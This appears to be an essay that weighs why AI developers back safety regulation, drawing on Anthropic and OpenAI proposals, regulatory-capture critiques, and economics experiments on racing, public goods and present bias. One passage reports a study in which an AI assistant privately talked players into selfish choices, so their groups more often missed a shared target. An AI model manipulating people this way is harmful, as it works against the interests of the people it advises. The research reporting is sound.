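|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | No | Fees, staff time, risk to trade secrets | No |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | No | A short delay to research | No |
| White House Accord (six companies) | No | Auditors and internal teams | No, though all six signed together |
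| Federal law (Anthropic's proposal) | Yes, if Congress passes it | Testing, longer delays, possible bans | Yes, it would cover them too |
| Limits on capability (OpenAI's proposal) | No enforcement specified | Delay at each threshold | Yes, developers would have to agree |

These measures would make each developer spend more on its own testing and security, or give up time, but none would collect a levy for a common fund. A developer that supports them may or may not support a levy. Each company would still control the fees it pays evaluators unless an outside body assigned the evaluators, as Anthropic proposed in June.

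A binding law can also change less than it seems to. thezvi worries that a company could treat required risk reports as a formality. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, while keeping a separate policy for its own use.

### Assurance about rivals

Developers who would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same are likely to ask for rules that cover every serious competitor and to care strongly about verification. They are also likely to do less on their own than they would accept as a rule for everyone.

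Anthropic's behaviour fits this well. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow progress because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He also described the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The waiting periods give a rough measure of the gap between private and collective provision, since Anthropic will wait 14 days alone but would accept 60 to 90 if the law made everyone wait. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic calls its 14-day wait a trial and Amodei might have asked Congress for more than he expects to get.

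OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. It also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". But a developer that mainly wanted this assurance would probably say who should check its rivals, and OpenAI's November essay did not.

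Evaluators can provide assurance only if rivals trust them. The American Conservative objects that METR, a research group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. One of that foundation's founders now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Still, OpenAI or Google might reasonably hesitate to rely on an evaluator with personal links to a competitor, so having an independent body assign evaluators would make the promises more believable.

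The problem is harder with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players choose whether to race. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the player behind uses the time to catch up. The newspaper argues that Amodei expects China to use a pause to catch up, since he wants to restrict its access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. It adds that satellites could count missiles to verify Cold War arms treaties, but that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but China would have to admit evaluators too.

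### Higher costs for smaller rivals

Critics see the calls for regulation as a way to protect the companies that already lead. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic takes on a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The article argues that the same person plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups gained from bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists because they opposed drinking and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally.

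Doescher (2026) makes the commercial version of the argument in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, claiming that Anthropic needs to keep the protection of a market with only a few strong firms unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

Fixed costs can have this effect even when nobody intends it. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years, about 200 million dollars a year, to act as an evaluator. Anthropic was on course for 65 billion dollars in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprinted newsletter. The contract would therefore take about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue, while the same bill would take 40 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in 500 million dollars a year. A smaller company would probably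 need fewer evaluators, but its costs would not fall in proportion to its size if each evaluator had to learn how the company trains its models.

The threshold determines whether the rules would cover such companies. On 17 October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) as a frontier model. The leading models take roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that it would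 eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

By 30 November his language was stronger. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious", he wrote, as quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. He added that a startup that adapts a freely available model above the threshold would "presumably" face all the same duties, which is his interpretation of the bill rather than something he quoted from it.

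Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. In November he answered that accusation by saying Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His proposals are better evidence on the accusation than either statement. A company seeking protection would probably want one federal law to preempt stricter state laws, and shelter from lawsuits for anyone who complied. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they follow the rules. OpenAI's June framework emphasizes preemption, which fits the accusation better.

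A company would want its closest competitors covered whether it sought assurance or wanted to burden its rivals. Companies far behind the leaders pose little threat in the race but would suffer most from fixed costs, so wanting them covered suggests a desire to burden rivals. If Anthropic is lobbying for the lower threshold, as Sacks claims, that supports the critics' case. It isn't conclusive, because training methods improve, and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations a few years from now could be as dangerous as a much larger one today. A useful test would be whether Anthropic would support a bill with the threshold at 10²⁷, which would still bind Anthropic.

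### Statements that cost nothing

A developer can also gain a good reputation by asking for a law that it doesn't expect to see. A developer doing this would probably make its boldest requests when a law is unlikely, avoid expensive steps of its own, and fall silent or ask for exceptions once a real bill approaches.

The politics of the autumn made such requests safe to make. Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chinese state media attacked the plan as an attempt to hold China back. The Accord then let the companies show concern without supporting any particular bill. Landymore (2026) mocked Altman in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* for worrying about the speed of progress as though someone else were in charge of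 it.

This explanation fits some leaders better than others. Musk's public endorsement committed xAI to nothing. OpenAI's November proposal left out the details that would make it expensive, but the company had already paused training and agreed to admit evaluators. Anthropic had done the most. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) treats Anthropic's evaluators as a credible signal because they cost money, threaten confidentiality and can publish bad news, while the second and third steps of Amodei's plan are demands on others.

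Amodei's requests also don't follow changes in politics very closely. He recommended a system of testing and auditing to the Senate in 2023, long before the current president dismissed the idea of slowing down. And if Sacks is right that Anthropic has written a bill and sent lobbyists to promote it, the company is doing more than making speeches. Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which only makes sense if the company seriously wants the law to pass.

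### Wanting to be bound

Present bias could also explain support for a law. A leader who expects to give in when a launch is close would welcome limits on his own company even if no rival accepted them, and he would make them hard to undo.

Anthropic meets the first condition but not clearly the second. It accepted the evaluators, the delay and the 14-day wait without asking its rivals to move first. Evaluators who can report a broken promise make breaking it more embarrassing, and a five-year contract with Accenture would be harder to drop than a statement on a website. But Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he named no one who could make it stop. OpenAI likewise said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender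 human control, but it gave nobody the power to enforce that commitment.

Amodei told readers not to trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that could include his own company. Yet the danger he described was mainly that some companies would abandon their commitments while others kept them, which is a worry about rivals more than about himself. Anthropic could bind itself, whatever other developers did, by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for breaking the 14-day wait. Currently, it can shorten or drop the wait the first time it becomes inconvenient.

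## Experiments on racing and on voting for binding rules

A company can ask for a law for many reasons, so its public statements are weak evidence of how it would choose if offered a binding rule. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by asking AI developers or their staff to choose between paying for safety themselves and paying a levy that binds everyone. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that don't mention cost, and from experiments in which members of the public or students play for small sums.

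AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers their concerns and how they disclose them, not who should pay for safety. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined themselves on a company's staff and said whether they would support a project with or without safeguards, but they weren't given a cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but the question didn't mention the cost, which made that easier to support.

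The same problem affects polls of the public. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 65 percent chose required review of AI systems and 22 percent chose voluntary review. Few of those voters run an AI company, so most were choosing a rule for other people to follow.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the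 last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also earned players slightly more points each round. If both players chose the safe option, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose the unsafe option, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player who had chosen unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. One player's setback never hurt the other, so the experiment resembles the version of the AGI race in which an accident harms only the firm responsible.

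The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in points, from a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, two players who always stay safe do far better than two who never do. But a single unsafe choice beats a rival who makes none, and even in the riskiest version it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Players who trusted their rival to be careful therefore had a strong reason to choose the unsafe option once.

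On average, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages and the regressions both show more unsafe choices at 10 percent.) Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference.

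They had also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how they raced. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. But players who avoided risk with their own money were about as likely to develop unsafely as those who sought it.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. When a player had just chosen safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. Players whose first choice in the race was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

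The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that of falling behind, is weaker, and "falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a summary of it. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening choice. Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were ahead.

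Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their predictions, which means they recorded them publicly before collecting any data. Those predictions did not include the effect of the rival's last move or the effect of falling behind. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions failed. They had also pre-registered a kind of statistical model that allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout. In that kind of model, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players who happened to meet each other.

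The researchers also added the 10 percent version after finishing the 60 and 90 percent versions they had originally planned. Many players had opened with an unsafe choice and then responded to their rival, which the original theory had not predicted. A revised theory predicted clearer differences at low risk, so the researchers ran a new group from November 2024 to July 2025. About 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those who played the 60 percent version. Differences in who took part, or when, could explain some of the gap between 64 and 56 percent, and the gap is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other traits. A smaller correction is that the race lasted nine rounds on average, not the ten stated in the instructions.

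The experiment supports the idea that people's caution depends on their rivals' caution, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because no one played without a rival. The players also couldn't agree to a common limit. Anyone who always expected the other player to race could compete for the prize only by developing unsafely.

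### A shared disaster

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,283 participants, mostly in groups of five, played a game about preventing a flood that threatened everyone in the group. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens, worth 5 cents each, and decided how many to give to a common pool. If a group of five gave at least 30, the players kept whatever they had left. If it gave less, there was an 80 percent chance that they all lost their tokens for that round. Players could not talk to each other and saw only the group's total.

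Here a player can gain by contributing even without a rule. Suppose the other four players give 24 tokens between them. A player who gives 6 keeps 4 for certain, while a player who gives nothing has a 20 percent chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. A player could therefore give up to 8 tokens to reach the target without being worse off on average. But if the others have already given 30, or have given so little that nobody could make up the difference, any further contribution is wasted. In the five-firm example, by contrast, a firm does better by keeping its money whatever the others do.

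Most of the groups were also exposed to outside persuasion, but 241 players in a control condition were not. These players gave 6.3 tokens each on average, slightly more than the 6 they needed, yet their groups missed the target in a quarter of all rounds. Some groups gave more than necessary while others fell short. The players earned an average bonus of 68 cents. If a rule had made everyone give exactly 6 tokens in every round, each would have earned a dollar. The players were willing to give roughly their share, but they had no way to be sure of the total.

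Small reductions in giving made groups miss the target much more often. In some groups, an AI assistant talked privately with each player and encouraged selfish choices, using arguments tailored to that player's attitude to sharing. Average giving fell by 14 percent, to 5.4 tokens, but the number of rounds in which a group met the target fell by almost half, from 3.75 out of five to 2.04. Players also earned less, with a bonus of 49 cents. One participant reasoned that since the group had reached 31 when they gave 8, giving 7 might still leave it at 30. If all five players had reasoned this way, the total would have dropped to 26.

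When the assistants encouraged cooperation, giving rose to about 6.6 tokens and groups met the target in just over four out of five rounds. Most of that improvement came in the first round and then faded, whereas the effect of the selfish advice lasted the whole game. Møller and colleagues were mainly interested in what this means for persuasive AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that appeals to responsibility could replace a rule on safety spending for long.

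The game is a good guide to AI only if safety has something like a threshold, such as a minimum amount of research needed to control a dangerous model. The players knew they needed 30 tokens. Developers don't know how much safety work is enough, and they disagree about what happens if they do too little, so they would probably find it harder to coordinate than the players did.

### Choosing to be bound

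Other experiments come closer to a vote on regulation, because players can choose the rules as well as their contributions. Most of these build on the standard public goods game, which works like the five-firm example. When people play it repeatedly with no way to penalise each other, average contributions usually fall almost to zero.

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players switch between that game and another. They divided 84 people into seven groups of 12. Before each of 30 rounds, every player chose one of two communities, each with its own common fund. In one, members could only contribute or keep their money. In the other, they could also see what each member contributed and pay to reward or fine that person.

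About two thirds of the players started in the community without fines. They could see what people in both communities were earning, and over the following rounds almost all of them moved to the one with fines. Contributions there rose close to the maximum, while the few remaining members of the other community gave almost nothing. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports the same result from an exact repeat with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. People who dislike the idea of penalties can evidently change their minds after seeing others do well under them.

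However, the scheme differs from a law on AI in two ways. Members paid to fine each other, which is closer to companies shaming or boycotting each other than to a regulator enforcing a rule. Each common fund also benefited only its own community, so players who stayed out of the community with fines got nothing from its members' contributions. An AI company that stays out of a safety agreement, by contrast, still benefits when its rivals cause fewer disasters, and it may overtake them while they are being careful.

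In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied the harder case, in which outsiders share the benefits. Players first decided whether to join an organisation that would penalise any member who held back money. Those who joined then voted on whether to set it up, and a single vote against could stop it. Anyone who did not join could keep all their money and still receive a share of what the members paid for.

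Self-interest alone would make such a partial scheme stable. In the five-firm example, a rule that binds only three firms leaves each of them slightly better off, while each of the two outsiders gains six times as much. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then lose money by continuing, so they would call the scheme off. Neither outsider would join, because joining would halve its gain.

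In the experiment, players frequently formed organisations, and contributions and group earnings rose when they did. But they often refused to form one that let somebody free-ride, so groups could fail to bind themselves even when everyone who had joined stood to gain. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), the published version of the study, emphasises the role of fairness in these results.

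This helps to explain why developers insist that rules cover all of their serious competitors. Players in the experiments behaved the same way with no market to protect, so this insistence may not be just an excuse, even though a partial agreement might leave its members better off than no agreement. Companies have a further reason to refuse a partial agreement, because an outsider's gain in a race can become the members' loss. A scheme that takes effect only when everyone has joined avoids this problem, because each firm must then choose between a rule for all and no rule.

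Putterman, Tyran and Kamei (2011), in *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, let players vote on the details of an automatic penalty. The players could choose settings that solved the free-rider problem or made it worse. Most groups soon learned to choose penalties that made contributing worthwhile, which suggests that ordinary voters can design a workable rule when they can try it out and see the results within minutes. Votes varied with players' willingness to cooperate and their political attitudes, among other traits, even though the same settings would have earned every player the most.

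### How far the results apply to firms

The experiments on choosing rules show that incentives alone can lead people to spend little privately yet support a binding rule. The players controlled their own money, so nobody could overrule them. They also paid their contributions and received the benefits in the same session, so they had little chance to put off a cost. Control rights and present bias may still matter inside real companies.

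The small stakes are a weakness of these experiments. Someone who might lose £2 risks little by being fair, or by copying a rival out of irritation. A company with billions at stake and shareholders to answer to may calculate more carefully. That could make it free-ride more than the players did, but it could also make it accept a partial agreement that the players would have rejected as unfair. Support for rules doesn't depend on a sense of fairness, since the purely self-interested partners in the model by Laufer and colleagues also gain from a rule that binds them both.

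Laboratory rules are also unusually easy to enforce. A computer collects every penalty, and everyone in the game is subject to the scheme or has at least had the chance to join. A vote among American developers would not bind their Chinese rivals, and players in Kosfeld's experiment tended to reject schemes that did not bind everyone.

The largest difference between a player in these experiments and a real company may be that a company contains many people, who can disagree. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes AI workers urging senior executives to pause development while both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. An experiment in which a single player stands for a whole company cannot reproduce that disagreement or show whether the engineers, the chief executive or the investors would cast the company's vote.

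A study of developers could fill much of this gap with a few questions about real money, such as a share of an annual bonus or of a team's computing budget. Researchers could ask people at several companies how much they would give to safety on their own, how much they would accept as a levy on every developer, and how much they would accept as a rule for their own company only. Half of the participants could be asked about payments starting now and half about payments starting in a year. If people supported the levy but refused a rule for their own company, that would point to incentives between firms. If they accepted such a rule for next year but not for today, that would point to present bias. If staff and executives answered differently, that would point to control rights. AIWI's survey suggests that researchers can reach employees at the leading companies, although executives may be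 harder to recruit.

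## Present bias: why someone may refuse to pay today and vote to pay next year

Unlike the players in the experiments on voting for rules, AI developers pay for safety work now and wait months or years for much of the benefit. That delay alone can lead someone to refuse to pay today and vote to pay the same amount next year, even if they have no rivals.

### The formula

For much of the twentieth century, economists assumed that people discount the future at a steady rate, so that each period of waiting multiplies a benefit's value by a factor δ (delta), slightly below one. Present bias adds another factor, β (beta), which applies once to everything after today, however distant. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of the research, write the total value of a plan as

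U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is the pleasure or pain a person feels in the present period, u₁ is what they feel in the next, and so on. If β is 1, only the steady discounting by δ remains. Estimates are usually close to 1 for δ and well below 1 for β.

Suppose δ is 1 and β is 0.6, and a manager is considering safety work that costs him 10 now and yields 15 a period later. Today he values the benefit at 0.6 × 15, or 9, which is less than the cost, so he refuses. If he is asked to plan the same work for next year, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally. He values the plan at 0.6 × (15 − 10), or 3, and accepts. When next year arrives, the cost is immediate again, and he refuses unless something holds him to his plan.

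This reversal happens whenever the benefit b is larger than the cost c, but βb is smaller than c. Ericson and Laibson give the example of a person who would rather nap today and exercise tomorrow.

Plain impatience doesn't cause this reversal. In a summary of research on voters, the American Economic Association contrasts someone who never plans to go to the gym with someone who plans to go and backs out at the last minute. Only the second person is inconsistent. With a β of 1 and a δ of 0.6, the manager would refuse to do the work today (9 against 10) and refuse to plan it for next year (5.4 against 6).

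Present bias can also shrink a budget without eliminating it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, describes a worker who chooses how much effort to make. Effort of e lowers her utility by e²/2 now and raises it by e a period later. She plans an effort of 1 for tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she chooses β. If β is 0.6, a manager in her position who planned to assign 100 engineers to safety would assign 60.

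The formula applies to pleasure and pain, and only indirectly to money. Ericson and Laibson quote the economist Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that a person who can borrow and lend freely should discount money at the interest rate, however he feels about waiting. A company with good access to credit should do the same. Present bias is therefore most likely to affect a company's decisions through unpleasant consequences that its managers feel when they decide, such as a postponed launch or an awkward meeting with investors.

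### Foreseeing the change of mind

A sophisticated person knows that he will refuse again next year. In the example, he would pay up to 3 today for a commitment device that forces him to do the work. A contract with a penalty for skipping the work would be enough. If the penalty were due immediately, it would have to be above 1, because he is only 1 short of accepting. If it were due a period later, he would discount it by β, so it would have to be above about 1.7.

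A person who is naive about his present bias expects that his current plans for next year will still appeal to him when the time comes. He doesn't object to a rule that requires safety work, but he thinks the rule is unnecessary, so he won't pay for it and may oppose it if it adds paperwork. A naive developer would sincerely promise voluntary safety measures.

Most models also allow for people in between, who know they are biased but underestimate how much. Laibson notes that such people will take a commitment device if it is free. When the choice is all or nothing, as with the manager's safety work, they must also expect their bias to be strong enough to stop them from doing it. If the manager believes his β next year will be 0.8, he expects to value the benefit at 12 and do the work, so he sees no need for a contract. He wants one only if he expects his β to be below two thirds.

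### Telling it from free-riding

Suppose that in the five-firm example, where each billion spent brings every firm 0.4 billion, the benefits arrive a year later and the firms' managers have a β of 0.4. (The two figures match only by coincidence.) A levy that makes each firm pay 1 billion now brings each 2 billion next year. The managers value that benefit today at 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 billion, which is less than the 1 billion cost, so they vote against the levy. If the same levy starts next year, they discount both the cost and the benefit. Its net value to them today is 0.4 × (2 − 1), or 0.4 billion, so they vote for it.

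A firm that only free-rides supports both levies, because it gains $1 billion from either. Comparing support for levies with different start dates can therefore distinguish free-riding from present bias. The table also includes a firm with present bias but no reason to free-ride. It faces the manager's choice on a larger scale, paying $1 billion for a benefit of $1.5 billion that goes only to itself. Each figure in the table is the value to the firm today, in billions of dollars.

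| | Pays alone now | Binds only itself, from next year | Levy on all firms now | Levy on all firms from next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding only (β = 1) | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Present bias only (β = 0.6) | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Both (β = 0.4) | −0.84 | −0.24 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

All three firms refuse to pay alone now and support a levy that starts next year. Developers show the same pattern in public, so their behavior is consistent with every row. Laws usually take effect some time after they pass, so a developer that supports one is agreeing to something both collective and delayed. We can't tell from its support whether it cares about others paying too or about paying later.

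Asking whether a firm would commit on its own to paying next year would not reveal present bias in a firm that also free-rides. Such a firm refuses, just like one that only free-rides, because next year it would still be paying 1 billion to get back 0.4 billion. Asking whether it would vote for a levy due today, and for the same levy due next year, would reveal the bias.

Even that test detects only a strong bias, because the firms in the example reject the immediate levy only if β is below 0.5. Ericson and Laibson report an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, who estimated a β of about 0.8 from people's choices about how much tedious work to do. At 0.8 the firms would support the immediate levy, because it would be worth 1.6 billion against a cost of 1 billion. To detect a bias of that size, a researcher would need to propose a levy that brought each firm between 1 and 1.25 times what it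 paid.

This narrow range also weakens present bias as an explanation of low safety spending. An executive who thinks a safety project is worth ten times its cost will not turn it down because of a β of 0.8.

Repeated delay can do more damage than a single refusal. Suppose β is 0.8 and some safety work costs 10 once, then brings 2 in every period until a date 20 periods away. Doing it now is worth 0.8 × 40 − 10, or 22. Doing it next period is worth 0.8 × (38 − 10), or 22.4. A naive manager waits, sure that he will do it next time. But each period waiting again looks better by 0.4, until too little time is left for the work to be worthwhile. He never does it, although at the start its benefits would have been four times its cost. A sophisticated manager sees that waiting two periods is worth only 20.8, less than doing it now, so he delays by one period at most.

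Climate policy raises the problems of both present bias and free-riding, because cutting emissions costs money now and benefits everyone later. *Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World* (Li, Wong and Zhao, 2026) models an economy in which households have present bias and each firm is too small to affect the climate. Left alone, the firms spend nothing on cutting emissions. Free-riding is enough to explain this, so low private spending is not evidence of present bias.

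Li and colleagues also find that the best carbon tax barely depends on how present-biased households are, though it depends heavily on their long-run discount rate. If safety spending works the same way, a government could set a levy without first measuring β. The start date matters for whether voters would accept the tax, which the model does not cover.

### When groups vote on their own self-control

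A levy is decided by a group, which may handle temptation better or worse than its members do individually. *Collective Self-Control* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2017) studies an economy in which the only problem is that people's preferences are inconsistent over time. People first decide how much to spend on commitments, and later decide when to consume. Either decision can be left to individuals or put to a vote.

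They find that people do best when they vote on both consumption and commitments, or on neither. If they vote only on consumption, nobody commits to anything. *Collective Self Control*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that voting only on commitments leads to more moderate commitments than voting on both. Whether it is better to vote on both or on neither depends on how present bias varies across the population.

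If both decisions about a safety levy were made by vote, a government would set the levy in advance and then decide whether to collect it when it fell due. If both were left to individuals, each developer would make its own promises and keep or break them. The worst arrangement would let developers bind themselves privately but allow politicians to release them later.

Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015), in *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, show how such a release can happen. Their voters can lock savings away in assets that they can't sell early, and politicians seeking election can borrow money to hand out. The numbers here are illustrative. A voter with a β of 0.6 has 100 to spend over two future periods, and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she spends. Ahead of time, she wants to spend 50 in each period, but when the first arrives she would rather spend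 62.5 and leave 37.5. She foresees this, so she locks away 50 for the second period.

A candidate for election then offers every voter 12.5 in borrowed money, which the government will recover through taxes in the last period. She votes for him because the payment lets her spend more now despite the money she has locked away. If she foresees this, she locks away 62.5 instead, but then she and the other voters want a payment of 25. Borrowing rises to the legal limit. If the limit is 50 or less, voters can offset the borrowing by locking away more, and they still spend 50 in each period. If the limit is above 50, they run out of money to lock away, and their commitments fail.

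A voter cannot prevent this by managing her own savings carefully, because they don't affect how much the government borrows. Bisin and colleagues find that banning the locked assets could leave people better off, since voters whose savings were not locked would not demand government borrowing to get around the restriction. They recommend constitutional limits on borrowing. According to a summary on Grantome of the grant that funded the research, politics does not seem to respond well to people's demand for commitment, and central decisions may make people less willing to commit privately.

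A levy that legislators can repeal faces the same pressure. In the five-firm example with a β of 0.4, every firm voted for the levy a year ahead. When it falls due, each firm values it at 0.8 billion against an immediate cost of 1 billion, so repeal would be worth 0.2 billion to each firm and 1 billion to all five. Together they would be willing to fund a lobbying campaign for repeal that cost less than 1 billion. Firms that free-ride but have no present bias would each lose 1 billion from repeal and would defend the levy. Developers' actions as a law's start date approaches are therefore better evidence than their statements when it was a proposal.

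*Collective Commitment*, a theoretical paper, gives a condition under which a group gains nothing by binding itself in advance. If power over the commitment is aligned in a certain way with power over the later decisions, the group can only agree at the start on a policy it would have ended up following anyway. Time-inconsistent preferences break this condition, so commitment can then help.

### Consistent directors, inconsistent board

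A company can reverse its decision even when nobody in it has a self-control problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example with two people who each discount the future at a constant rate, Constantine with a discount factor (δ) of 0.5 and Patience with one of 0.8. They decide together by adding up their valuations.

Suppose Constantine and Patience are the two directors of a company considering the same safety work as before, which costs 10 now and yields 15 a period later. Constantine values it at 7.5 − 10, or −2.5. Patience values it at 12 − 10, or 2. The total is −0.5, so the board refuses. If the work starts a period later, Constantine multiplies his loss by 0.5 and Patience multiplies her gain by 0.8. The total becomes −1.25 + 1.6, or 0.35, so the board accepts.

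Constantine always opposes the work and Patience always supports it, whether it is planned for today or next year. Because Constantine cares less about anything in the future, Patience has more influence over plans for next year than over decisions for today. When next year comes, Constantine's objection regains its full weight and the board cancels the work.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members have different discount rates, any way of combining their preferences that is consistent over time must either ignore some unanimous wishes or follow one member alone. With voting, majorities can also prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose payment schedules for others with different discount rates showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

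They mention that this could occur on company boards, whose members differ in age and investments. In an AI company, some directors may plan to sell their shares soon while others care mainly about the next generation. A chief executive with complete control could avoid this inconsistency, since the company would then have only one discount rate. Present bias measured in a company's decisions may therefore result from divided control.

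### Few people pay to be bound

Present bias can explain support for AI rules only if developers foresee their own weakness and want protection from it. Most people show little desire for such protection. Laibson finds that nearly all the evidence of demand for pure commitment comes from devices that behavioural economists designed for experiments, and that participants who accept restrictions will rarely pay for them. He lists only a few products that people buy purely to restrict themselves, including software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand.

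People are more willing to make commitments that are free. Ericson and Laibson describe a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which about two thirds of students chose binding deadlines for their coursework, with penalties for lateness. Other students, who had to meet evenly spaced deadlines, did better work. The students who set their own deadlines may have underestimated how much they would put work off, or they may have wanted to keep time for other things.

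People are often wrong about what they will do later. In one study of retirement saving, 68 of every 100 employees said they saved too little, and 24 of those 68 planned to save more within two months. Only 3 of the 24 did so over the next four months, though some of the others probably forgot. Augenblick and Rabin's participants had a β of about 0.8 but behaved as if they expected it to be close to 1, so they were almost fully naive about their present bias.

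*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) measured what people lose by not wanting to commit to a payment schedule. The experiment involved about 4,500 customers of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. One group had the usual loan, which they could repay at any time within three months. Another had to make monthly payments and owed a small fee if they were late. A third could choose between the two.

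Compulsory monthly payments cut the average cost of borrowing by 19 percent and made customers 17.5 percent less likely to default and lose the jewellery they had pawned. Yet only 11 percent of customers who were given a choice chose monthly payments. Those who would have declined them gained at least as much as everyone else from being required to pay monthly. On average, customers put their chance of recovering their jewellery at 92 percent, although 44 percent of the lender's loans ended in default.

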